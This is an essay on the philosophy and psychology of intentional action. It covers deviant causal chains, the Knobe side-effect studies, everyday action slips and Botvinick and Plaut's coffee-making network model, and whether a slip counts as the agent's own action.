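Myles Brand proposed that nothing may come between the mental state and the start of the bodily process it causes. This rules out the climber's attack of nerves. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, similarly traces the problem to the climber's awareness of what he is contemplating, which Magill takes to be the immediate cause of the movement. Keil objects that Brand's condition is too strict, because such a gap often occurs when people act normally. Brand's condition also leaves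 the gunman's case unsolved, since nothing unusual came between his intention and his shot.

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop instead required the movement to be sensitive to the agent's intention, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. This requirement handles the climber's case well, because his nerves would have opened his hand just the same if he had intended to let the rope out slowly. But the gunman's finger was sensitive to his intention in the required way, so the requirement doesn't solve the case of the pigs.

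One could extend the condition to the result as well as the movement. This would exclude the gunman's case, because the pigs would have trampled the man even if the gunman had meant only to wound him. But it would also wrongly exclude a visitor who intentionally rings a doorbell that would have made the same sound however loudly she meant to ring it. Sensitivity to the agent's intentions can also depend on someone else. Suppose a bystander could read the climber's mind and move his hand by remote control, always in line with what he intended. The movements would follow every change in the climber's intentions, but it is doubtful that he would be the one making them.

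The last repair adds a requirement of control or skill. This correctly implies that the climber did not let go intentionally, since he lost control of his hand. But it makes the definition nearly circular, because letting go under one's own control is hard to distinguish from letting go intentionally. John Searle's version requires the intention to remain effective throughout the action. Keil replies that nobody, expert or beginner, can influence a bullet once it has left the gun.

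Bratman's conditions avoid this difficulty by requiring skill beforehand. Under them, the gunman did not kill the pigs' victim intentionally, since the death did not depend on his skill at shooting. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye by luck also fails to meet them. But the fourth condition requires success to depend on skill "in an appropriate way", and deviant chains were a problem because nobody could say which ways were appropriate. Like Shaffer's proposal, the third condition leaves unclear how closely events must follow the plan.

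Alvin Goldman thought that philosophers could leave this question to neuroscience, which would discover how desires and beliefs normally produce action. Keil compares this to looking in nature for the difference between a medicine's effects and its side effects. That difference depends on what people want from the medicine. Similarly, scientists would need to know which causal chains count as deviant before they could look for what they have in common. And neuroscience could not explain what went wrong in the gunman's case, because the problem occurred outside his body. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, is more hopeful. He argues that three standard examples all violate proportionality, a general constraint on causation that roughly requires a cause to be neither too specific nor too general for its effect.

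Davidson came to think that a complete set of conditions was impossible. In the introduction to his essays, he reports that his later work contradicts an "optimistic footnote" in his first paper on the subject, where he had looked forward to finding sufficient conditions for intentional action. His reason, as Keil explains, was that such conditions would amount to a strict law connecting attitudes with actions, and he believed there were no such laws. He may be wrong about that, but none of the repairs covers every case, even though people easily agree about the climber, the nephew and the gunman.

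### Foreseen side effects

Cases where people knowingly cause something they are not aiming at are a different test of the Simple View. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe defines a side effect as an outcome that the agent knows her behaviour will produce but that is not the behaviour's purpose. Bratman's example is a runner who enters a marathon knowing that it will wear down her shoes.

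Philosophers have described foreseen side effects in three ways. Henry Sidgwick proposed counting as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable, because nobody can escape responsibility for bad consequences by pleading that she did not want them. Alfred Mele held in 2001 that people cause side effects knowingly but never intentionally, though he later withdrew this claim. Bratman holds that a person can cause a side effect intentionally without intending it.

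To show that the runner does not intend to wear down her shoes, Bratman compares this with reaching the track by nine, which she does intend. She works out how to get there in time, and she adjusts her route if she finds she is going the wrong way. But she does not look for ways to wear down her shoes, and she would not run differently if they were holding up well.

On the other side, *Contrastive Intentions* presents it as highly plausible that rational people form an intention to do whatever they decide to do. If the runner thought about the damage to her shoes and went ahead, she might seem to have decided to damage them, and so to have intended it. But it is more natural to say she decided to run in spite of the damage.

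Bratman nevertheless thinks she may wear down the shoes intentionally. This is clearest if they are a family heirloom and she notices the damage as she runs. His explanation is that we use the two notions for different purposes. We use people's intentions to explain and predict what they do, so we should ascribe an intention to damage the shoes only if it would affect the runner's conduct. But we call actions intentional partly to hold people responsible for them, and she is responsible for damage she knowingly does to something that matters to her.

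### What people ordinarily call intentional

In *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997), Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people to judge how intentional various behaviours were. People agreed closely, whether or not they were given a definition. When asked what it means to do something intentionally, they mentioned a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action would lead to it, an intention to perform the action, and awareness of what one is doing. A further study showed that people also require skill when they judge actual cases.

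Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the first of these studies with samples of 46 and 817 people. They again found high agreement, with or without a definition. They also found that people rated actions as more intentional when they took the perspective of the person acting than when they took an observer's.

Since the five conditions include an intention to perform the action, they seem to support the Simple View. But Knobe soon came to think that he and Malle had concluded too hastily that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment.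 The chairman answers that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman does not care about helping it.

Knobe assigned each person to one story at random. The chairman's aim and his indifference were the same in both stories. Yet 82 per cent of those who read about the harm said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the help said that he had *not* helped it intentionally.

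To check that the result was not limited to companies and the environment, Knobe told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill, caring only about the hill. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said the lieutenant had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said he had not taken them out intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise might explain why people called the bad side effects intentional more often than the good ones.

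Both samples were small, but according to a review, *The Knobe Effect*, other studies have found the same pattern with many stories, in different cultures and at different ages. The pattern's implications for the concept of intentional action are more controversial.

Knobe and Burra (2006) argue in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that people decide whether someone had an intention by considering his state of mind, but decide whether he acted intentionally partly by considering whether what he did was good or bad. This is close to Bratman's distinction between what someone intends and what he does intentionally.

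Other explanations don't require a change in the concept. Perhaps people call the harm intentional mainly to convey that the chairman is to blame, because "he didn't do it intentionally" would sound like an excuse. Or perhaps the two stories differ causally as well as morally. According to *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (2021), people regard an outcome as intentional to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. If the chairman had cared about the environment, he could have prevented the harm by rejecting the programme. In the other story, caring about the environment would have given him one more reason to do what he did anyway. So the harm depended causally on his attitude in a way that the help did not.

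McGuire (2014) is more sceptical, arguing that the effect shows how people use psychological words in hypothetical thought experiments and is probably an artefact of the stories themselves. If so, we can learn little from the chairman's case about how people judge one another in daily life.

The results are a problem for the Simple View if we take people's answers at face value, because many who say that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment deny that it was his intention to harm it. *Intentional Action and Intending* (2006) reports two more studies that seem to show the same thing, but argues that the Simple View is still the best way to understand the evidence. Knobe does not treat ordinary usage as the final authority. People may call something intentional when it is not, just as they may misapply any other word.

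### Acts that nobody intended under the description

Suppose nobody, including the chairman, intended to harm the environment. On the Simple View, nobody harmed it intentionally, although the chairman harmed it knowingly and may be just as much to blame. If Bratman is right, or if people's answers are a good guide, he may still have harmed it intentionally. The lack of a matching intention therefore rules out intentional action only if the Simple View is true.

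But the chairman knew what the programme would do. The man at the light switch did not know he was alerting a burglar, and neither Bratman's account of side effects nor Knobe's experiments give any reason to think he did so intentionally. Similarly, the driver at the junction was not aware of her lapse as it happened, even if she had foreseen that she might make one. So she did not go to her old house intentionally in the way that the chairman may have intentionally harmed the environment. If she did anything intentionally on that part of the journey, it was under another description, such as taking the familiar turning.

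## What is a slip, and why do slips happen?

The driver signalled, watched the traffic and steered into the familiar turning as well as on any other evening. The turn was wrong only because it did not lead where she intended to go. Since her slip was not a lack of skill, it is harder to say what kind of failure it was and why competent people are prone to it.

### Mistakes in performance

Anscombe introduced the idea of a mistake in performance in section 32 of *Intention*, with the shopper and the detective. In her version of the story, the shopper's list has butter on it, but he buys margarine. Frost points out that he may have mistaken the margarine for butter, in which case a false belief explains the purchase. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone thinks that false beliefs explain all mistakes in performance. Anscombe thought otherwise, and gave the example of someone who says to herself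 "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. She could do this without confusing the two buttons. Frost calls a mistake in performance "basic" when no false belief explains it, and includes plain clumsiness, as when someone trying to press a button stubs her thumb on the side of the machine.

Slips are a narrower category than basic mistakes. Amaya, in *Slip-Proof Actions*, describes them as displays of misdirected competence and says they rarely involve clumsy movements. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, similarly restricts slips to routine or habitual action. A novice gymnast who attempts her first cartwheel and ends up in a handstand has carried out her intention badly, but she has not slipped, because she did not yet know how to do a cartwheel. Mylopoulos also excludes a pedestrian so lost in thought that he misses the green light, because he fails to carry out his intention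 at all rather than carrying it out wrongly, as someone who slips does.

### What slips are not

J. L. Austin told two stories about donkeys in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) to distinguish doing something by mistake from doing it by accident. Two neighbours keep their donkeys in the same field, and one decides to shoot his own. In the first story, he shoots his neighbour's donkey by mistake because he thinks it is his. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he shoots his neighbour's by accident.

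In the first story, the man made a mistake in judgement: he hit the donkey he aimed at but was wrong about whose it was. In the second, he was right about which donkey was his, but the shot went wrong because of what the animals did. Neither story involves a slip. But suppose he used to look after his neighbour's donkey and haltered it every morning. If he now goes out to halter his own and absent-mindedly halters his neighbour's, even though he can easily tell the two apart, he has slipped.

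A change of mind is not a slip either, as with the traveller who decided to stay for the concert. In Mylopoulos's example, someone intends to take out the garbage after dinner, but is tempted by the couch and decides to leave the garbage until morning. Mylopoulos therefore ties slips to the intention guiding what a person is doing at the time, which philosophers call a proximal intention, rather than to earlier plans.

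Giving in to the couch may also be weakness of will, which philosophers have traditionally understood as acting against one's own judgement about what is best to do. In "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999), Richard Holton proposed instead that a person is weak-willed if she too readily revises a resolution, an intention formed partly to hold out against inclinations she expected to have. Someone who resolved at dinner to take out the garbage however tired she felt, and then gave up the idea because she felt tired, is weak-willed in Holton's sense. Someone who thought all evening that she ought to take it out, but never resolved to, is weak-willed only in the traditional sense. In both cases she stays on the couch because she has settled on staying there, at least for now, whereas the driver never settled on going to her old house, even briefly.

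Finally, an outside force may move a person's body, as when somebody jiggles a man's hand and he spills his coffee. A neurological condition called anarchic hand is harder to classify because the force comes from inside the body. The lecture slides *The Interface Problem* quote a clinical report about a patient whose right hand picked up a cup of tea and brought it to her mouth. She knew the tea was too hot and had just said she would let it cool, and she had to use her left hand to put the cup back. Her intention had no influence on that movement, whereas in a slip the intention helps to produce the wrong movement. The driver would not have been on that road if she had not intended to go home.

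| Case | Does the agent still hold the intention? | Are the relevant beliefs true? | Does the agent guide the movement? | What standard does the action break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: haltering the familiar donkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent's own intention |
| Mistake in judgement: Austin's first donkey | Yes | No | Yes | The belief behind it breaks the standard of truth |
| Accident: Austin's second donkey | Yes | Yes, until the animals move | Yes, up to the shot | None through the agent's error, though the intention fails |
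| Change of mind: leaving the garbage until morning | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Weakness of will: giving up the resolution | No, on Holton's account | Yes | Yes | The demand not to give up resolutions too readily |
| Outside force: the jiggled hand | Yes | Yes | No | None, because the agent does not act |

The column on beliefs needs some care. At the junction, the driver may have falsely assumed that she was on her way home. But she knew where she lived, so this assumption does not explain the turn the way the man's false belief explains the shot in Austin's first story. Some slips involve no such assumption. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) describes a person who planned to lock the door without putting the chain on, but put it on anyway while thinking that this was not what they wanted to do.

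### From intention to movement

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) used about 1,000 incidents to work out how an intention normally leads to an action. Of these, 200 came from his own collection, and many of the others came from earlier studies and accident reports. His model is built from schemas, units of memory that can each control a learned piece of behaviour, such as braking or following a route. A "parent" schema can activate "child" schemas that control parts of the behaviour. In this model, an action comes about in three steps.

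1. The person forms an intention, which Norman identifies with the highest-level schema, for instance the one for driving home.
2. The intention activates the schemas for the parts of the action. Schemas can be more or less active, and many are active at the same time, because people usually have several things under way.
3. Each schema has triggering conditions, such as reaching a certain junction. An active schema takes effect when the situation matches its conditions well enough, and the more active it is, the looser the match can be.

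A person performing a skilled action needs to specify only its top level. Norman intends to drive home, and the schemas for steering, braking and following the route control most of the driving while he talks to a passenger. If he wants to go to the fish store, which is almost on his way, he has to add a schema that takes effect where the routes divide. If that schema is not active enough when he gets there, he continues on the better-learned route and arrives home without any fish. The driver's slip has the same structure, since her new address required her to leave a route she had driven hundreds of times, and the schema for leaving it was not active enough at the junction.

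Norman sorts slips into three families according to the step at which something goes wrong. The first consists of errors in forming the intention. Sometimes the person specifies the action too loosely and does it to something similar, as when one person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. In other cases, which Norman calls mode errors, people do what would be right in a different situation. For example, one man picked up his office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it.

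In the second family of slips, the wrong schema becomes active or the right one loses its activation. In what Norman calls a capture error, a familiar habit takes over from a similar action. One person who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King". Something in the surroundings can also activate a schema. Another person, standing outside a visitor's room, meant to telephone the department secretary with the room number but dialled that number instead. When an intention loses activation, people may continue the action without knowing why, like one person who stood staring into the refrigerator.

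In the third family, the right schemas are active but take effect at the wrong time or not at all. A runner who was counting his steps decided to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead of him, but she greeted him first, and he answered "Thirty-three". In other cases, thinking of an action replaces doing it, as when someone thinks of asking for more coffee and later complains that there isn't any.

Norman defines a slip as performing an action that one did not intend, which is broader than the definition in the table. Someone who types a sentence into a text editor in command mode may believe that it is ready for text, which would be a mistake in judgement. The man who shouted at his telephone probably did not believe that someone was at the door.

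The three families are also weak evidence for the model, because Norman sorted the slips by the causes the model suggests. He acknowledges that many slips fit more than one category and that most have several causes. His argument for a further part of the model is stronger. People often notice a slip while making it, sometimes just too late to stop, so something separate from whatever selects the action must be comparing what they do with what they intended.

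### Diaries and attention

The most detailed evidence about when slips happen comes from the psychologist James Reason. In a study published in 1979, he asked 35 people to keep diaries of their slips for two weeks. They recorded more than 400, or roughly six a week each. A later one-week diary study of 189 healthy volunteers found an average of 6.4 slips each, with large differences between people. Volunteers who felt more stressed did not report more slips.

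Diaries can include only the slips people notice. Norman points out that when someone forgets both an action and the intention to do it, there is little to alert them or anybody else. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, a study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes from another set of diaries, examines the many ways people discover their errors. Norman describes a woman who poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it and realised her mistake only when she wanted coffee and saw the leftover juice.

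Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, summarise the main patterns in Reason's data. People slip mostly when they are distracted, and at points where more than one action could follow what they have just done. The slip is usually a familiar sequence from another setting, carried out in full. People may repeat something they have already done, skip ahead, or switch to another task, which tends to be one they do more often. For example, one of Reason's volunteers was going through the back porch to get the car out and stopped to put on boots and a gardening jacket.

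Mylopoulos explains these patterns by combining learned motor routines with two kinds of attention. On her account, a motor schema stores the features that stay the same each time a person performs a certain kind of action, such as the order of movements in reaching for an object and grasping it. It leaves open other details, including the direction and force of the movement. Selective attention supplies those details by picking out the object to act on. Sustained attention keeps the right schema active until the action is finished.

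If selective attention fails, the person does the right thing to the wrong object, like someone who pours orange juice on cereal because the carton is next to the milk. If sustained attention fails, the person may leave out a step, repeat one, or switch to another routine, like someone who goes to the sink to wash a dish and washes their hands instead. These intrusions of habit are among the most common slips, and Mylopoulos reports that they account for up to 40 per cent of slips in some diary studies.

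She contrasts slips with the "yips", in which an expert golfer's wrist jerks during an easy putt. According to an influential theory, anxiety makes the golfer attend to movements that normally run automatically, which disrupts them. Slips usually result from too little attention.

For sustained attention, Mylopoulos relies on experiments by Manly et al. (1999). Participants saw one digit after another and had to press a key as fast as possible for every digit except 3. In earlier work, people's performance on this task had predicted how many everyday slips they reported. But when the researchers made the 3s more frequent or the sessions shorter, performance no longer distinguished people who reported many slips from those who reported few. Participants still had to hold back at each 3, so the link seems to depend on keeping one's mind on a monotonous task for a long time. This supports Mylopoulos's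 account of intruding habits, although pressing a key at the wrong moment is a very simple example of such a habit.

Slower performance may also help people avoid slips. Clark (2010), in *Oops! I can’t believe I did that!!*, induced slips in the laboratory by having people practise a sequence of movements and then occasionally changing a cue. Older adults avoided slips better than younger ones, apparently by performing more slowly.

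These explanations all assume that a cue or habit triggers the wrong action regardless of what it will achieve. Köster (2021), in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?*, proposes that slips come from goal-directed processes, which go wrong when a person retrieves the wrong information about which action leads to which result. The driver would then have chosen the road to get home, using out-of-date information about where it led. Köster reported supportive results in a conference talk, which is slight evidence so far, but the proposal would explain why slips so often resemble what the person was trying to do.

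### A network that makes coffee

In Norman's model and many later ones, the mind contains a hierarchy of schemas that matches the structure of the task, with a unit for making coffee above units for adding sugar and adding cream. Botvinick and Plaut built a computer model that produced slips without such a hierarchy.

Their model is a neural network, a set of simple units with adjustable connections between them. The input units represented the features of the object the simulated agent was looking at and of the object it was holding. The output units represented actions such as "pick up", "pour" and "look at the spoon". Between them were 50 hidden units. The activation of unit *j* depends on the activations *a*ᵢ of the units connected to it and on the strengths *w*ᵢⱼ of those connections:

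*a*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ))

The formula turns the total input into a number between 0 and 1. The hidden units also received their own activations from the previous step. This made the network "recurrent", so it could respond to earlier events as well as to what was in view.

Botvinick and Plaut trained a neural network on four versions of a coffee-making task, each with several dozen steps. The sugar came from a packet or a bowl, and went in before or after the cream. They also trained the network on two versions of a tea-making task, with sugar but no cream, and on 267 single steps that showed which actions were possible with which objects. At each step the network produced an action, and a learning procedure compared that action with the correct one and slightly adjusted the network's connections. After 20,000 passes through the training examples, the network made no errors in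 300 test runs, even when an instruction to make coffee or tea appeared only at the first step or not at all.

To imitate distraction, they added a random number to each hidden unit's activation after every step. The numbers averaged zero, and their variance set the amount of noise. Because they added the noise after the network had selected an action, it affected only what the network carried forward to the next step.

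With a little noise, the network made most of its errors where one part of the task ended and another began, usually by performing a complete part in the wrong place. It added sugar twice, or left it out and went on to the cream. When making tea, its most common error was to add cream, which belonged only in coffee. With more noise, it began to make errors within the parts as well. In one case, it opened the cream carton, looked at the cup and put the carton down without pouring. Botvinick and Plaut compare the errors under severe noise to those of some patients with brain damage, who have difficulty with everyday tasks.

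The second helping of sugar shows how the slips arise. After the network adds cream, its hidden units form one pattern if the sugar is already in and a slightly different one if it is not. The cup looks the same in both cases, so only this difference determines the network's next action. If noise moves the first pattern close enough to the second, the network adds sugar again. The pattern usually starts to shift several steps earlier, but the shift has no visible effect until the next action depends on whether the sugar is in.

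Botvinick and Plaut found that the two patterns are closest together halfway through adding the cream, so noise can most easily turn one into the other at that point. They predicted that people, too, would make more errors at the next transition if they were distracted in the middle of a part of the task than near its end. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by interrupting people as they repeatedly made coffee. A successful prediction is better evidence than a match with slips psychologists had already recorded.

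The network also reproduced the effect of habit. Botvinick and Plaut retrained it with different proportions of coffee-making and tea-making and measured the odds of its adding cream to tea. The odds were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common. With more coffee in training, a smaller disturbance was enough to make the network add cream to tea. The coffee-heavy training corresponds to the driver's first week in the new house, when she had driven the old route far more often than the new one.

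Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, objected that the account turns schemas and goals into by-products that do not affect behaviour. They compared the network with their own hierarchical model and concluded that people's flexibility requires explicit goals. For example, someone who finds the sugar bowl empty may use honey because it serves the same purpose. It is hard to see why a network that has learned only which step follows which would make that substitution. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also argues that the network fails to account for goal-directed behaviour and that its method of learning is implausible. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine when circumstances changed, and factors other than how often steps had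 occurred together influenced what they did.

In a 2006 reply, Botvinick and Plaut argued that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken details of one implementation for limits of the theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. On learning, they had already explained in 2004 that the long training represented the slow strengthening of a habit and did not include the quick learning that comes first. Their network also had the advantage that the same noise produced both omissions and repetitions, whereas Cooper and Shallice's earlier hierarchical model needed a different kind of disturbance for each.

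The network shows that slips can arise without a stored hierarchy of plans, but not that people lack such a hierarchy. It also leaves out an intention that persists through the error, which matters for the definition of a slip. When noise changes the pattern for tea into the pattern for coffee, nothing else in the network still represents tea as the task. The driver's intention to go home survived her wrong turn, which is why she recognised the mistake when she saw the old house. To explain that, the network would need something like Norman's separate monitor.

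### Actions in which one cannot slip

If a slip is an error in putting the parts of an action together, a person should not be able to slip in an action that has no parts. Amaya uses this idea to identify basic actions, the ones a person does without doing anything else as a means. Philosophers often give raising an arm as an example, but they disagree about how to tell which actions are basic. Amaya proposes that a person's basic actions are exactly those in which that person cannot slip.

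The argument depends on his explanation of slips. Most actions need a plan, in the modest sense of some arrangement of smaller actions, which the person may improvise. Under time pressure, or with too much on her mind, she uses only part of what she knows in forming the plan, and habit fills in the rest. She may then clear the breakfast table by putting the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. In his dissertation, *Slips* (2012), Amaya calls slips the price of being able to act without thinking too much. The proposal follows in three steps:

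1. If an action has a plan, the agent can slip in doing it, by replacing, misplacing or omitting one of the smaller actions.
2. So if the agent cannot slip in doing it, it has no plan.
3. An action without a plan is one the agent does directly, and is therefore basic.

Conversely, a basic action involves no smaller actions that she could get wrong in this way.

Amaya's evidence comes mainly from speech. An English speaker may say "Freudian flip" for "Freudian slip", but will not say "Sreudian slip", because no English word begins with the sounds "sr". Speakers exchange and omit words and individual speech sounds, but they do not normally make mistakes in the tongue and lip movements that produce a single sound. Amaya concludes that uttering a single speech sound is basic for a fluent speaker, though it may not be for someone learning the language.

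Typing errors suggest that basic actions can extend beyond the body. When skilled typists hit the wrong key, they use the finger that normally strikes that key. A typist who types *w* instead of *e* uses her ring finger, so she selected the wrong key rather than moving her middle finger too far to the left. Amaya argues that, for a skilled typist, striking the key is the basic action, and moving the finger is not a separate step that she could get wrong.

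Michael Thompson denies that there are any basic actions. He argues that someone who moves from A to C passes through some point B, so moving from A to B is a smaller action by which she gets to C. The same reasoning applies to every smaller movement. Amaya replies that an agent need not divide an action just because it can be divided. A practised agent may move from A to C without treating the movement to B as a means of getting there.

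Hornsby suggests that saying a whole sentence is basic for speakers, since they do not seem to know how they put the words together. Amaya answers that people sometimes catch themselves just before saying a wrong word. He argues that they could not do this unless they were keeping track of the words as well as the thought.

Amaya's test has the advantage that it does not rely on people's own sense of how their actions are structured, which he thinks can be wrong. Frost holds that how agents think of what they are doing largely determines how their actions divide. The two views could conflict over a typist who thinks of herself as moving her fingers but whose only errors are in choosing keys.

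The word "cannot" is the weak point, because researchers can observe only that people do not slip in a certain way, and a slip that nobody has recorded may just be rare. Amaya accepts that speakers sometimes break the sound patterns of their language when they are exhausted or repeating nonsense syllables very fast, so he restricts his claim to normal conditions. The coffee-making network shows why this restriction matters. With little noise, the network mostly kept the parts of the task intact, so it could easily have seemed unable to slip while adding cream. With more noise, it made errors within that part too.

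## Is a slip the agent's own action?

Nobody forced the driver to go to the old house, and getting the car there safely took skill, so she seems to have driven there herself. But philosophers usually explain what makes something a person's action by citing her intention, and the driver did not intend to go there. They disagree about what else could make the drive her action.

### Intentional under some description

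Davidson argues in "Agency" (1971) that the drive is hers if she did it intentionally under at least one description. The man who intentionally spilled what was in his cup, thinking the coffee was tea, meets this condition. So does a naval officer who intentionally sinks the ship in front of him, thinking it is the *Tirpitz* when it is the *Bismarck*.

Davidson also applied the test to errors that nobody makes on purpose, such as misreading a sign or miscalculating a sum. He counted them as actions because a person who makes such an error acts with an intention but fails to carry it out. Someone who misreads a sign is trying to read it, just as the driver was trying to get home.

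In *Trying slips* (2005), Peabody objects that slips lack the false belief that connects the officer's intention to the ship he sank. In Peabody's example, a woman going to a meeting on the third floor steps into a lift and presses 7. She has not confused the buttons. Davidson's criterion requires a description under which she pressed 7 intentionally, and Peabody rejects three ways of finding one.

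If she believed 7 was the button for the third floor, she made a mistake in judgement and did not slip. We could say instead that she intentionally pressed *a* button, but she was not out to press just any button, as a small child who has just learned how might be. Peabody also denies that a specific intention brings a more general one with it. If intending to eat a steak included intending to "do something", and the intention made your mouth water, the watering would fulfil the general intention and so count as an action. Finally, we could say that she intentionally stretched out her finger. Peabody replies that this is not what she saw as worth doing, and that it does not help with longer slips, such as William James's example of absent-minded people who went to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and got into bed.

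Peabody concludes that slips are actions but are not intentional under any description. Here Peabody asks more of Davidson's criterion than it was meant to provide, since the description under which an action is intentional need not show what went wrong or what made the action attractive. If the woman intentionally stretched out her finger, and that event was also the pressing of 7, then the pressing was her action, even if describing it as "stretching" explains little about it.

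Amaya defends a similar reply with a real case. On 1 January 2009 a police officer, Johannes Mehserle, shot Oscar Grant dead on a railway platform in Oakland, California. He had warned Grant that he was going to use his Taser, which he carried on his left side, but he drew the gun from his right. Amaya, relying on the court record, takes this to have been a slip. He argues that we should describe it piece by piece, and that Mehserle intentionally drew the weapon from his right holster, held it in both hands and pulled the trigger. These were not reflexes or idle movements, and he was aware enough of them to have stopped if he had thought he was reaching into his pocket. In the same way, the driver intentionally signalled, turned and joined the road south.

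A person can do something intentionally without having chosen every feature of it. Mehserle may have drawn intentionally without intentionally drawing from the right-hand holster, which he had no reason to prefer and good reason to avoid. Similarly, if a passenger had asked the driver why she was turning, she would have said "to get home", not that she didn't know she was turning. She might have noticed her mistake only when she heard her answer.

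Davidson's criterion also depends on his view that the turning, the journey and the arrival at the old house can be one event. In *Agents and Their Actions*, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman deny that actions are events. They also hold that when a person does one thing by doing another, the two are typically different actions. And they think some human actions are not intentional under any description. If they are right, the arrival at the old house cannot count as the driver's action just by being the same event as something she did intentionally.

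### Trying without a matching intention

Peabody's own proposal starts from Hornsby's early view, in *Actions* (1980), that every action is an attempt. Someone who is suddenly paralysed can try to raise an arm although nothing moves, so Hornsby located the trying inside the body, before the movement. Peabody thinks "trying" has two senses. In one, it is close to intending, and the woman in the lift was trying to press 3. In the other, it is something already visibly under way, and she was trying to press 7.

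The climber whose nerves loosen his grip shows why the second sense matters. If someone told him that he had been trying to let go, he could truthfully answer that he had not been trying to do anything just then. Peabody therefore holds that a movement is a person's action if it is a voluntary attempt in the second sense, whether or not it matches an intention. This view gives the natural verdict in both cases, that the woman pressed the button and that the climber did not drop his partner.

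It is less clear what makes her movement an attempt to press 7 and not a failed attempt to press 3. If we set her mind aside, we have only the movement and its result to go on. Peabody suggests finding out by interrupting people. Suppose Kerstin has asked for water and Martin, by a slip, is about to pour her orange juice. If she stops him, everybody can see what he was doing without inspecting his intentions. But they can see it only because they already take him to be a host filling glasses, with ordinary aims. Without some link to his aims, it would be hard to distinguish his pouring from a well-coordinated spasm, and we couldn't call it a slip, because the word implies an intention that he failed to carry out.

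### An attempt that the agent's reasons do not settle

Amaya, in *The Argument from Slips*, keeps this link to the agent's intention but denies that what she did simply reflects her reasons. He argues against philosophers influenced by Anscombe who think that an agent's reasons are part of what her action is. On their view, asking "Why?" and "How?" about an action reveals a structure of means and ends, which is also the structure of the agent's reasons. They think her reasons are related to the action as a statue's shape is to the statue, and are not a separate cause.

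Amaya models his argument on one that David Hume used about perception. An illusion can seem just like seeing something as it is, which suggests that the two share an experience that does not depend on things being as they appear. The argument about action goes as follows:

1. In a slip, a person acts on an intention but does not act as she intended.
2. While the slip is happening, neither she nor an observer who does not know what she intends can normally tell it from a success.
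3. The best explanation is that slips and successes have something in common, an attempt to carry out an intention.
4. In a slip, the means and ends in this attempt do not match the agent's reasons.
5. Her reasons therefore do not constitute the attempt.
6. Acting for a reason always involves an attempt of this kind.
7. Acting for a reason therefore involves something that the agent's reasons do not constitute.

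The driver illustrates the fourth step. She walked to her car to drive out of the car park, and she took the road south to get home. But if a colleague had asked her beforehand how to get home, she would have described the road north. If we infer her reasons from the journey, we have to say she reasoned against what she knew, which makes her look irrational when she was merely not thinking about the move.

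An opponent can reject the third step. The drive may only have resembled an attempt to carry out an intention, just as the climber's hand opened as if he had meant it to. Amaya replies that slips usually come close to what the agent intended. The driver went to her former home, not to her uncle's. A person who calls a partner by the wrong name may use their child's name, but is unlikely to use the president's. When speakers substitute one word for another, the wrong word almost always belongs to the same grammatical category as the right one. An intention that merely set off some movement would not produce such near misses. This evidence supports the third step better than the resemblance in the second does, because it concerns how slips come about.

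Another objection is that a theory of action should start from actions that go well. Anton Ford compares this with anatomy, in which a general theory of the body begins with living and healthy ones. Amaya answers that an unsuccessful performance need not come from a faulty process. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's intuitive judgements often break the rules of probability, and attributed this to rules of thumb that usually work well. Habits also usually work well, and on Amaya's view no separate, foolproof process for carrying out intentions broke down at the junction. Ford could still say that reasons constitute successful actions and that slips have to be understood by comparison with those actions. To rule this out, Amaya needs the third step of the argument, the claim that slips and successful actions share a core.

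### Acting on a habit instead of a belief

The target of *Out of Habit* is a wider assumption, which Amaya calls the principle of doxastic guidance ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). According to this principle, when a person acts with an intention, her beliefs about how to achieve what she intends guide what she does. His argument is short:

1. A person who slips acts with an intention.
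2. Her beliefs about how to achieve what she intends do not guide the part of her action that goes wrong.
3. So people can act with an intention without this guidance.

A critic of the first premise might say that habit interferes with agency, as it does in the Stroop task. People in this task have to name the colour a word is printed in, and they do badly when the word names another colour, because they cannot help reading it. Amaya points out that people make errors or slow down in the Stroop task even when they know about the problem, whereas noticing a slip in time is usually enough to prevent it. Mehserle also wasn't struggling to reach his left holster while his right hand did something else. He had acquired the habit of drawing from the right because it was an approved way to subdue a suspect, which is what he now intended to do. Other things he did suited a Taser. He moved back to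 gain distance, and he pulled the trigger once, though police train to fire a gun two or three times.

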